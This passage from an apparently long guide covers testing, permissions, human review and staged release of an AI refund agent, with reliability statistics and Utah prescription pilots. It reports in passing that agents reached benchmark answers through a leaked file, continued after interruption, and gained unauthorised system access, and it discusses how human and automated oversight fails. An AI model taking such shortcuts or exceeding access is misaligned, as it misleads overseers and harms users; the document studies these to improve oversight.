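where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident in a wrong refund scores only 0.19 for that request. Rabanser and colleagues also measure calibration and discrimination separately. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

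**Safety** is whether the agent keeps to its rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

Severity is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the second, the airline section of τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of that section's 50 tasks, so the researchers used the remaining 26.

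The agents attempted each task five times. Where a model's settings allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic. They also used GPT-4o to reword each request in five ways, disrupted tool calls with 20% probability, and changed the names and formats of data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used GPT-4o to check whether it had broken any rules.

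Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, averaged over the two benchmarks:

| Measurement | Lowest of the 15 agents | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 80% |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| – same outcome | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| – to failed tools | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| – to reworded requests | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| – calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
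| – discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Safety | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Overall reliability (without safety) | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved most, while outcome consistency changed little. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order.

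Most agents handled failed tools well, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. This matters more for an agent that handles refund requests, which customers word in different ways, than for one that receives requests from a program in a fixed form.

The discrimination results are also discouraging for the desk. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence did little to separate their successes from their failures, so it would be a poor guide to which requests a shop should leave to the agent and which it should send to clerks. GPT-5.5 did better, with a discrimination score of 0.72, but it would still give a failure higher confidence than a success more than a quarter of the time.

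Accuracy and consistency can improve at different rates. On the airline tasks, Princeton gives OpenAI's GPT-5.2 an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.80. GPT-5.5, released about four months later, scored 79.5% and 0.83. Accuracy rose by 19 points, but repeated runs agreed only slightly more often.

### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. Under their formula, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. At the invented desk, that agent would cause ten catastrophes a week. They treat safety as a separate, hard constraint, so good consistency cannot make up for any decline in it.

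An agent can break rules and still get a high safety score. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 on the airline tasks, although it broke a rule in 6.4% of them. The score weights violations by severity, which averaged 0.6, so it comes to 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96. At the refund desk, the same violation rate would mean 64 broken rules a week. This estimate is rough because it comes from a handful of violations on 26 tasks, but the most common violation across all the models, charging or refunding the wrong amount, is relevant to the refund desk.

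### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

Part of the gap between reliability and accuracy comes from how the scores work. An agent that fails almost everything is very consistent. The least accurate of the 15 agents, at 17%, had an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than that of several agents that were right more than 60% of the time. When such an agent goes from always failing a task to sometimes passing it, its consistency falls. Robustness was also close to its maximum for many models, so it had little room to rise. The comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is less open to this objection, because both models were right more than half the time.

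Until agents are perfectly accurate, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do. A more general objection is that reliability will come with accuracy, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but point out that current agents are far from it.

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, recommended the paper but criticised several choices. The overall score weights its parts equally, although a bank would care far more about broken rules than about varying costs. Some measurements may overlap and count the same quality twice. The predictability scores depend on agents' reports about themselves, and the model that judges harm makes errors of its own. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and advise users to look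 at the individual measurements that matter for their work. For the refund desk, those are outcome consistency, robustness to rewording, and safety.

They also argue that their measurements could have given early warning of the failures at Replit and in New York City's chatbot. Nobody ran the measurements on those systems beforehand, so the claim is plausible but untested. Outcome consistency would have given little warning about the chatbot if it gave every business owner the same illegal advice.

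The preprint gave much lower figures. *New Paper*, the researchers' own summary of it, puts outcome consistency at 30% to 75%. Several readers then noticed a mistake in the formula, which gave a task zero unless all of its runs agreed, and the team has since corrected the figures. The old ones are closer to the share of tasks on which every run had the same result. The team also found that some agents could get the answers to GAIA from a file in a folder they had access to, and others from websites that had copied the benchmark. It closed those routes before publishing the current scores.

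None of the 15 models is among today's best. The repeated runs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on business tasks suggest that the leading models have become more consistent, but those runs did not measure robustness, predictability or safety in the same way.

### What 60 test cases can establish

The refund agent's 54 passes in 60 are a sample, and its success rate on all similar cases could be higher or lower than 90%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that rate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. A standard formula for it, Wilson's, is

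(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. For 54 passes in 60 it gives a range of 80% to 95%. The clerks' 87% lies well inside that range.

Many teams use a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which here gives 82% to 98%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. The simpler formula fails most obviously on a perfect score. For 60 passes out of 60, it gives a range of 100% to 100%, as if the agent could never fail, while Wilson's formula gives 94% to 100%.

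The agent and the clerks handled the same 60 requests, so comparing them case by case makes better use of the data. Suppose the agent passed six cases that the clerks failed, and failed four that they passed. If the two were equally good, each of those ten cases would be like a coin toss, and ten tosses produce a split at least as uneven as six to four about 75% of the time. The test therefore gives no real evidence that the agent is better.

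The uncertainty grows when the desk weights the results to predict an ordinary week. Suppose the agent passed 29 of the 30 routine cases, 17 of the 20 exceptions and eight of the ten cases meant for a person. The desk would expect it to mishandle about 62 requests a week, compared with 75 for the clerks. But the range for the routine pass rate alone is 83% to 99%, which means between about 5 and 130 mishandled routine requests a week.

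Testing more cases narrows the range slowly. To halve its width, the desk would need about four times as many.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose the desk defines a wrongful payment as one that goes to the wrong person, goes out twice, or exceeds the price of the order. The agent makes none in 60 independent runs. If the true rate is r, the probability of seeing none in n runs is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, and it is very close to

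r = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 60 clean runs the limit is about 5%, so the desk could still make up to 50 wrongful payments a week. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, or one a week, it would need about 3,000 clean runs. If one run produced a wrongful payment, it would need about 4,700 runs in total for the same limit.

The rule assumes that the runs resemble the requests the agent will receive, so a limit based on honest customers' requests does not apply to fraudulent ones.

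### Why repeating the same case is not enough

Running each of a team's 60 cases 50 times gives 3,000 results but still tests only 60 requests. Suppose that 1% of the desk's requests, about ten a week, mention a name change and always cause a payment to the wrong person. A random set of 60 requests has a 55% chance (0.99^60) of containing none of these, in which case the 3,000 results will be clean and the team won't detect the fault.

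Repeated trials of one case share the same customer, order and wording, so they tend to succeed or fail together. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested a version of Claude Sonnet on 87 tasks and found a correlation of 0.78 between repeats of the same task, where 1 would mean that all repeats of a task had the same score. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time, so the repeats still showed which successes were dependable.

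For estimating the average success rate, n cases with k trials each are worth about

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent trials, where ρ is the correlation between repeats. At 0.78, ten trials of each of the desk's 60 cases are worth about 75 independent trials, not 600. With the same budget, the desk would learn far more about its average by running 600 different requests once each. It would need the repeats to find out whether the agent gives the same answer twice.

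Different cases can be related too. If 14 of the test cases involve the same courier and the agent misunderstands the rule about that courier, it will probably fail all 14. The desk should count those failures as one problem and assume its confidence interval is too narrow.

### A rule for releasing the agent

The desk can now write a release rule. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the measurements separate and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin. A team that sees the results first may be tempted to choose a minimum that its agent already meets. The desk's rule might require all three of these conditions:

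| Condition | Test | Minimum for release |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the baseline | Random past requests, each run once, with the clerks' original decisions graded in the same way | Fewer errors than the clerks, by more than chance would explain |
| Consistency | Five trials of each of the 60 test cases | pass^5 of at least 90% on routine cases; clerks take over any kind of request with mixed results |
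| Severe errors | 3,000 different past requests in the test system | No wrongful payment |

The agent with 54 passes does not yet meet the first condition, though it may turn out to be good enough. If its true accuracy is 95%, testing it on about 300 random requests would give a range of roughly 2.5 points either side, just enough to separate it from the clerks' 92.5%. In practice, the desk would need a larger sample, because the clerks' figure is also an estimate.

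The erratic agent would fail the second condition, with a pass^5 of 59%. The steady agent could meet it if its failures fell outside the routine cases, but the clerks would have to keep handling the cases it always gets wrong.

The third condition is less work than it sounds, because the desk receives 3,000 requests in three weeks and a program can compare each payment with the order record without an expert judging whether the customer deserved it. Even an agent that passes could make up to one wrongful payment a week, so the manager has to decide whether the shop can bear that. If it can't, it would be better to have code block such payments than to spend heavily on more testing to lower that limit.

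The minimums should also depend on whether someone reviews the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable when it acts alone. The desk's figures are for an agent that pays customers without review.

Passing the rule clears only the version the desk tested. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold. Anthropic suggests moving cases into a regression set once an agent has learned to pass them. The team keeps running this set and expects the agent to pass nearly every time. If the desk's agent passed fewer of these cases after a small change to its instructions, the desk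 would have a reason to stop and investigate. A new model would have to meet all three conditions again, including the 3,000 clean runs.

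## Setting permissions, approvals and human review

Even an agent that met all three of the refund desk's conditions for release could make up to one wrongful payment a week. Permissions limit how much damage a mistake can do, while approvals and reviews let a person stop or correct it. The workflow map already contains most of the information a team needs to set these controls, because it records the systems each step uses, who may decide, and whether someone can undo the result.

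### Deriving permissions from the map

The team goes through the map and lets each step read and change only what that step needs. For the invented desk, the result might look like this:

| Step | May read | May change | Limit that code enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request | The customer's message | Nothing | None needed |
| Find the order | Orders, by number, name or postcode | Nothing | Passes on one order only |
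| Verify the customer | Account details for that order | The verification record | The model cannot write this record |
| Check that the order is eligible | That order and its delivery record | Nothing | Sends the request to a clerk if no rule applies |
| Set the amount | Recorded prices | The proposed amount | Never more than the customer paid |
| Pay the refund | The proposed amount and the original payment method | One payment on that order | Customer verified; a supervisor approves anything above 100 |
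| Notify the customer | The decision and the amount | One message to the address on record | The amount matches the payment |

If a single agent performed every step with one set of login details, they would have to cover everything from reading messages to paying, and the agent could misuse any of that access if it made a mistake at any step. At PocketOS, a token made for managing web domains could also delete the database. The harness can limit access by creating a separate credential for each request, which works for only one order and expires when the request closes.

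A limit on each payment is not enough, because an agent can repeat a small mistake many times. A thousand payments of 100 would cost the shop 100,000. If the desk normally pays out about 6,000 a day, code could halt all payments when the day's total reaches 8,000, until a supervisor has looked at them.

### Limits that teams use in practice

Pan and colleagues found similar limits in the working systems they studied. One team's agent diagnoses faults in online services but can only read the live system, so it writes bug reports and engineers make the changes. The team also uses an interface that hides the details of the production systems from the agent. At the refund desk, such an interface might let the agent refund an order but not use the payment system's other functions.

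Teams whose agents make changes have the agents work first in a sandbox, an isolated environment where programs check each change against rules before it reaches the live system. Another team gives its agent the same access as the employee using it. Agents that deal with customers tend to have tighter limits, such as a fixed set of documents, a fixed order of actions, and required approval at critical steps.

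Each limit leaves a gap. A read-only agent can still reveal what it reads, and 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. Rules in a sandbox catch only the problems that someone anticipated. Giving an agent the same access as the employee using it stops people from using the agent to open files they could not open themselves, but most employees have more access than any one task requires. For example, a clerk may open any order in the shop, but an agent handling one request needs to open only one order.

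### Approval points and delays

Steps that nobody can undo need an approval point or a delay. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, includes cases in which users regain control only after a consequential action has begun or finished. It also includes agents that carry on after someone tries to interrupt them. The desk's approval point must therefore come before the payment, and the team should test the stop button while a payment is waiting. The payment system itself should refuse to pay after a stop, whatever the model does next.

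Whether an approval point is worth its cost depends partly on the reviewer. If p is the chance that an action is wrong, d the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches, L the loss from a mistake and k the cost of one review, approval pays for itself when

p × d × L > k

Suppose a clerk's time costs 30 an hour, so a two-minute review costs 1. If 2% of payments are wrong, each wrong payment loses the whole sum, and the clerk catches half of them, then review saves more than it costs on average for payments above 100.

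A delay takes less staff time. The shop could hold each payment until the next morning, which would matter little to customers who already wait four days. Overnight, code could compare the waiting payments and find two for the same order, or 30 to the same card, which a check on each request alone might miss. But a delay helps only if the shop finds the mistake before the payment goes out.

### When approval becomes a formality

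In VentureBeat's August survey, more organisations expected to keep human approval than a month earlier, but approval helps only if the approver would notice a mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent and approved or rejected its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more approval requests.

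The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. But the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious, whereas a wrongful refund can look like any other. If the invented desk's reviewers caught only 13.6% of mistakes, approval would save more than it costs only on payments above about 370.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This figure is weaker evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe.

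#### Trust in the machine's answer

People also accept wrong answers when they have few cases to review. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among the most experienced, from 82% to 46%.

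In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that time pressure generally lowered accuracy in their experiments, while reliance on the AI remained strong. In an experiment with 450 people, half received 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, still less than half, compared with 20% for the other group. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it is unclear which helped.

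The way a company describes its agent may also affect how carefully people review its work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had 813 human resources and finance managers spend up to 20 minutes checking five documents with planted errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents, others that an "AI employee" had, and the rest that a human employee had. The label made no significant difference on average.

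The "AI employee" label did make a difference among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on organisational or workflow charts, about 23% of those in the initial survey. In that group, it lowered a combined score for finding real errors and avoiding false alarms from 0.44 to about 0.37. It also raised requests for a second review from 50% to about 72%, and managers assigned themselves less of the responsibility. These results are preliminary, and the subgroup effect needs to be replicated. News reports have already omitted that qualification. For example, *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an article on IBM's site, applies the finding to managers in general.

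#### Better displays

Giving reviewers a clearer record of what the agent did may not be enough for them to catch its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that works in a web browser. In the first, participants could watch the agent, correct its plan and read its record, but they and the agent still got ten of 12 attempts wrong on a question about the savings from annual aquarium passes. One participant, ordering food, believed a record that listed three items in the basket when there were only two.

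The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The last study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. Its result is still a reason for companies to measure whether reviewers find errors, not just whether they like the display.

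#### Loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that as a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice and know less about the current situation, so they are less prepared to take over when it fails. Designers also tend to automate the easy parts and leave people the parts that require the most skill.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this idea to AI agents. They argue that long use of automation weakens the critical thinking and alertness that oversight requires. Someone learning a new job with an agent may never acquire the skill. Much of their evidence concerns other kinds of automation or comes from users' own reports, so it is still unclear how quickly people lose skill by supervising agents.

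At the invented desk, a clerk who has judged thousands of refund requests can recognise an odd one. A clerk hired after the agent took over the routine requests would lack that experience, which is another reason for clerks to keep handling some of those requests. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding pauses at points that need thought. They cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its decision before forming their own. For important cases, a clerk could therefore decide before seeing the agent's answer.

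### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

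The volume of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The company closed the gap mainly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

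The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. If the 89% applies to early 2025, about nine times as many changes now received no human review.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This could mean the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or that people had not been catching much. He and colleagues interpret the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against a gradual one. Reversals do not reveal every defect or show whether the code has become harder to maintain. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may fare worse.

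A refund desk should be cautious about following this example, because developers can usually reverse a faulty code change, while the desk can rarely recover a payment.

Less human review also occurs at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of it. That gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted. Contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" had less than 30% of their changes reviewed. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written changes, so agents cannot explain all of the difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects,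 found that most changes people made with AI closed without an explicit review.

### The case against relying on a human in the loop

Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that adding a person to approve an agent's work often creates only the appearance of oversight. Giving an agent a goal delegates both the action and the judgment about how to carry it out, which they call "delegated discretion". A navigation app suggests a route to a destination, while an agent might decide which tasks to do, which records to trust, and when the job is finished.

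In their account, effective oversight has four parts. The person must know what the agent can and cannot do, and be able to observe its work, control its permissions and direction, and intervene in time. Companies usually add pause buttons and approval requests, which help with intervention, but neglect knowledge and observation. A clerk cannot use a pause button well without knowing what the agent has done.

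Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where an agent had to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group instead of calculating averages for each fly and combining them. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the test. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

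Reviewing every step is rarely practical, however. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Adding reviewers may not solve the problem either. Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that when OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, an AI company, several teams saw signs of trouble but each had only a partial view.

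A company that makes employees responsible for an agent without giving them the means to supervise it may turn them into what researchers call "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they could not prevent. Passi and Singh want companies to decide in advance who can stop an agent, revoke its credentials and inspect its records, and to give those people enough time and training. Their fieldwork shows how oversight can fail in one demanding setting, but not how often it fails elsewhere.

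#### Fewer human approvals

The best reply is to have software approve the stream of small actions, because people are poor at it. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. People caught only six of the 116 it let through, so adding a human approver would have achieved very little. Leaving small actions to software could let people concentrate on fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. At the company He and colleagues studied, the rate of reversals did not change, which also suggests that less human review need not cause immediate harm.

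This is a good argument against routine approvals, and Passi and Singh would accept much of it, since they also say that reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of an agent. It is less convincing for mistakes of judgment, because Anthropic's check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Using one fly to represent a group is none of these, and a wrongly approved refund would also look like ordinary work.

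The 39% may overstate how well people examine plans, because users can reject a safe plan when they want something different. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product needs fewer interruptions, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Mitchell and colleagues summarise what overseers must be able to do: watch for anomalies, interpret the output, guard against over-relying on it, and disregard, override or reverse it. They object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision.

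An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. An ordinary refund desk would probably not count as high-risk, but its manager would still have to ask how much a reviewer can catch.

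### How many refunds to review

At two minutes each, reviewing all 1,000 requests would take the invented desk 33 hours a week, a third of the time the old process took. Reviewing only the 220 exceptions and a random 5% of the 780 routine requests would mean 259 reviews, which would take 8.6 hours.

The test results in the previous section suggested that the agent would mishandle about 62 requests a week, including 26 routine ones. The value of each plan depends on how many of these the clerk notices.

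| Plan | Hours a week | Mistakes left if the clerk catches all they see | Mistakes left if the clerk catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 62 | 62 |
| Review all 1,000 | 33 | 0 | 31 |
| Review the exceptions and 5% of the rest | 8.6 | 25 | 43 |

If the clerk catches half the mistakes, the second plan corrects more than twice as many per hour as reviewing everything. But it leaves 741 routine requests unread each week, with about 25 mistakes among them. It also depends on software recognising exceptions. If the software misses one in ten, 22 exceptions a week will pass as routine, and the 5% sample will include only about one of them.

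The sample is also slow to reveal a new fault. If the agent begins to mishandle eight routine requests a week, the sample has about a 66% chance (0.95^8) of missing all of them in the first week, and a 19% chance of missing all of them for four weeks. By then, 32 customers would have received the wrong decision. If the clerk reads the sample after the payments have gone out, the desk can use it to estimate the error rate but cannot prevent those mistakes. The overnight delay would let the clerk read the sample before the payments go out.

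A clerk can check a decision in two minutes, but making it from scratch takes longer. A clerk should decide the 50 requests that no rule settles, and could also decide the 39 sampled requests before seeing the agent's answers. If each of these requests takes six minutes, the second plan takes 14.6 hours in total, still less than half the time needed to review everything.

The desk can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding a few wrong decisions to the queue each week, with code that prevents them from taking effect. The manager should tell the clerks about these tests and let them know straight away when they miss one. If the clerks caught 45 of 50 over ten weeks, their true rate would probably be between 79% and 96%. If they caught only 10 of the 50, the desk would do better to use the review time for writing stricter rules in code or for returning some kinds of request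 to the clerks.

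## Releasing in stages and watching the agent at work

The invented refund desk has tested its agent on past requests, limited its permissions and planned its reviews. Live requests may still differ from past ones, and no test can show how customers will react to the agent's decisions. In a staged release, the agent gains authority gradually, and the team sets the conditions for each step beforehand. The desk's plan might look like this:

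| Stage | What the desk measures | What permits the next stage | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run, two weeks: the agent decides every live request, with no effect | Mistakes by the agent and the clerks on the same requests | Fewer mistakes than the clerks, by more than chance; no wrongful payment | More mistakes than the clerks, or a wrongful payment |
| Suggestions, four weeks: the agent proposes and a clerk carries out the decision | Proposals that clerks correct; planted errors that they catch | Clerks correct under 5% of proposals and catch at least 80% of planted errors | Clerks correct more than 8% in any week |
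| Small share, ten weeks: the agent pays 100 low-risk requests a week | Complaints and repeat messages, compared with similar requests that clerks handle; a later review of every payment | No wrongful payment; no clear rise in repeat messages | One wrongful payment, or a clear rise in repeat messages |
| Wider action: the agent pays routine requests and a clerk approves exceptions | Random samples and the other measures described below | A new kind of request begins with its own shadow run | A severe error, or a change to the agent that fails its tests |

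### Two weeks of shadow running

In a shadow run, the agent works on live cases but its output has no effect. The clerks decide each request as usual. The agent gets a copy of the request and of the order as it stood before the clerk opened it, since a refund already on the order would reveal the clerk's decision. Its proposed payments go into a separate record, and its messages are not sent.

Suppose the hypothetical desk receives 2,000 requests in two weeks, and the agent and the clerk agree on 1,820 and disagree on 180. A supervisor judges those 180 without knowing which decision came from the agent, and finds the agent right in 110 and the clerk right in 70. If the two were equally accurate, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

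The agent and the clerk can agree and both be wrong, so the supervisor also checks a random 200 of the 1,820 requests on which they agreed. In four of them, both made the same mistake. That suggests about 36 shared mistakes among the 1,820, although the true number could plausibly be between 14 and 92. Adding these 36 to the other mistakes gives about 106 by the agent and 146 by the clerks, or 53 and 73 a week. The estimates from the 60 test cases were 62 and 75 a week. At six minutes per request, the supervisor's checks take 38 hours in total.

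The record also contains an apparent double payment. A customer wrote twice about the same kettle, and the agent refunded it both times. The shadow system had discarded the first payment, so the agent saw an order with no refund. Because this explanation is convenient, the team tests it by rerunning both messages with the first payment on record, and the agent declines to pay again.

Gift sets account for 24 of the agent's 70 unshared mistakes, although only about 60 of the 2,000 requests involved one. The map has a rule for when a customer returns part of a set, but none for dividing a discount on the whole set. The manager writes the missing rule and uses code to send gift-set requests to the clerks until the agent passes a new shadow run on them. For everything else, the agent moves on to making suggestions.

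The agent beat the clerks in the shadow run, but that isn't enough to justify going straight to payments, because the run cut it off from customers. If the agent asked for a photograph of a broken kettle, it never received one, so the desk could judge only whether the request was sensible. The two-week run in autumn also included few of the unwanted presents that people return in January.

### From suggestions to payments

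When the agent makes suggestions, clerks can still prevent its mistakes, but a low correction rate is reassuring only if they also catch the planted errors. This stage also shows whether a review takes two minutes, since a clerk who has to reopen the order and reread the policy may need the full six minutes.

In the small-share stage, code selects the low-risk requests. It might select requests for refunds of up to 20 that involve one order and are covered by a rule in the written policy. If 300 requests a week qualify, code can randomly assign 100 to the agent and leave 200 to the clerks, so the two groups are comparable.

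Suppose 4% of the clerks' customers write again about the same refund. Over ten weeks, about 40 of the agent's 1,000 customers would do so if it served them as well as the clerks do, and about 80 if it caused twice as many repeat messages. The desk would almost certainly notice that difference, but a rise from 40 to 50 could easily be chance.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health launched a pilot in Utah in which its AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot covers only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor.

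ABC News describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, physicians review a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves an escalation or a side effect. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes this sample as weekly. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

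A hundred cases are enough to expose a bad system. If physicians would agree with only 80% of a system's prescriptions, it has almost no chance of meeting a standard of 95 out of 100. A system with a true agreement rate of 90% would pass about 6% of the time, while one at exactly 95% would fail about 38% of the time. If physicians agreed in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. If they agreed in 475 of 500, the range would narrow to between 93% and 97%.

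These numbers are much less informative about rare harm. By the rule of three, no serious events among 100 patients is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and none among 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. Serious reactions to acne creams are probably much rarer than that, so the app could meet this target even if it prescribed badly. Similarly, if one patient in 200 has another disease that looks like acne, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients has it, and an 8% chance that none of the first 500 does.

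The agreement rate may also make the system look better than it is. The two physicians work independently of each other, but both see the AI's prescription before they decide, which makes them more likely to agree with it. If they see only prescriptions, they also can't find patients whom the app wrongly turned away.

An older Utah pilot shows how much the definition of agreement matters. Since January, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the first five months, when physicians still reviewed the AI's decisions. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For 97% of them, either that physician or a second one found the renewal appropriate. The system would miss a 95% target if only the first physician's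 agreement counted, but meet it if either physician's did.

A team should therefore define what counts as agreement before it sees any results, and decide who will judge it. Doctronic's own physicians produced these figures, and the state has since begun an independent review.

The state has set stricter targets for a third company, Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most nine disagreements. The AI must also hand a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

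### What to watch after release

No single measure is enough once the agent is at work, because each one can improve while the work gets worse.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Refunds that never arrived or were for the wrong sum | A payment can go through correctly to a customer the shop should have refused |
| Corrections by staff | Mistakes caught before they reach a customer | A fall may mean that clerks have stopped checking |
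| Handoffs to people | Requests that the agent's rules don't cover | A fall may mean that the agent has started guessing |
| Complaints | Wrong refusals and confusing replies | Customers who receive too much rarely complain |
| Cost per finished case | Repeated attempts and extra work for clerks | A quick, wrong refusal counts as a cheap finished case |
| Random samples | Errors that nobody reports | A small fault may fall outside the sample |

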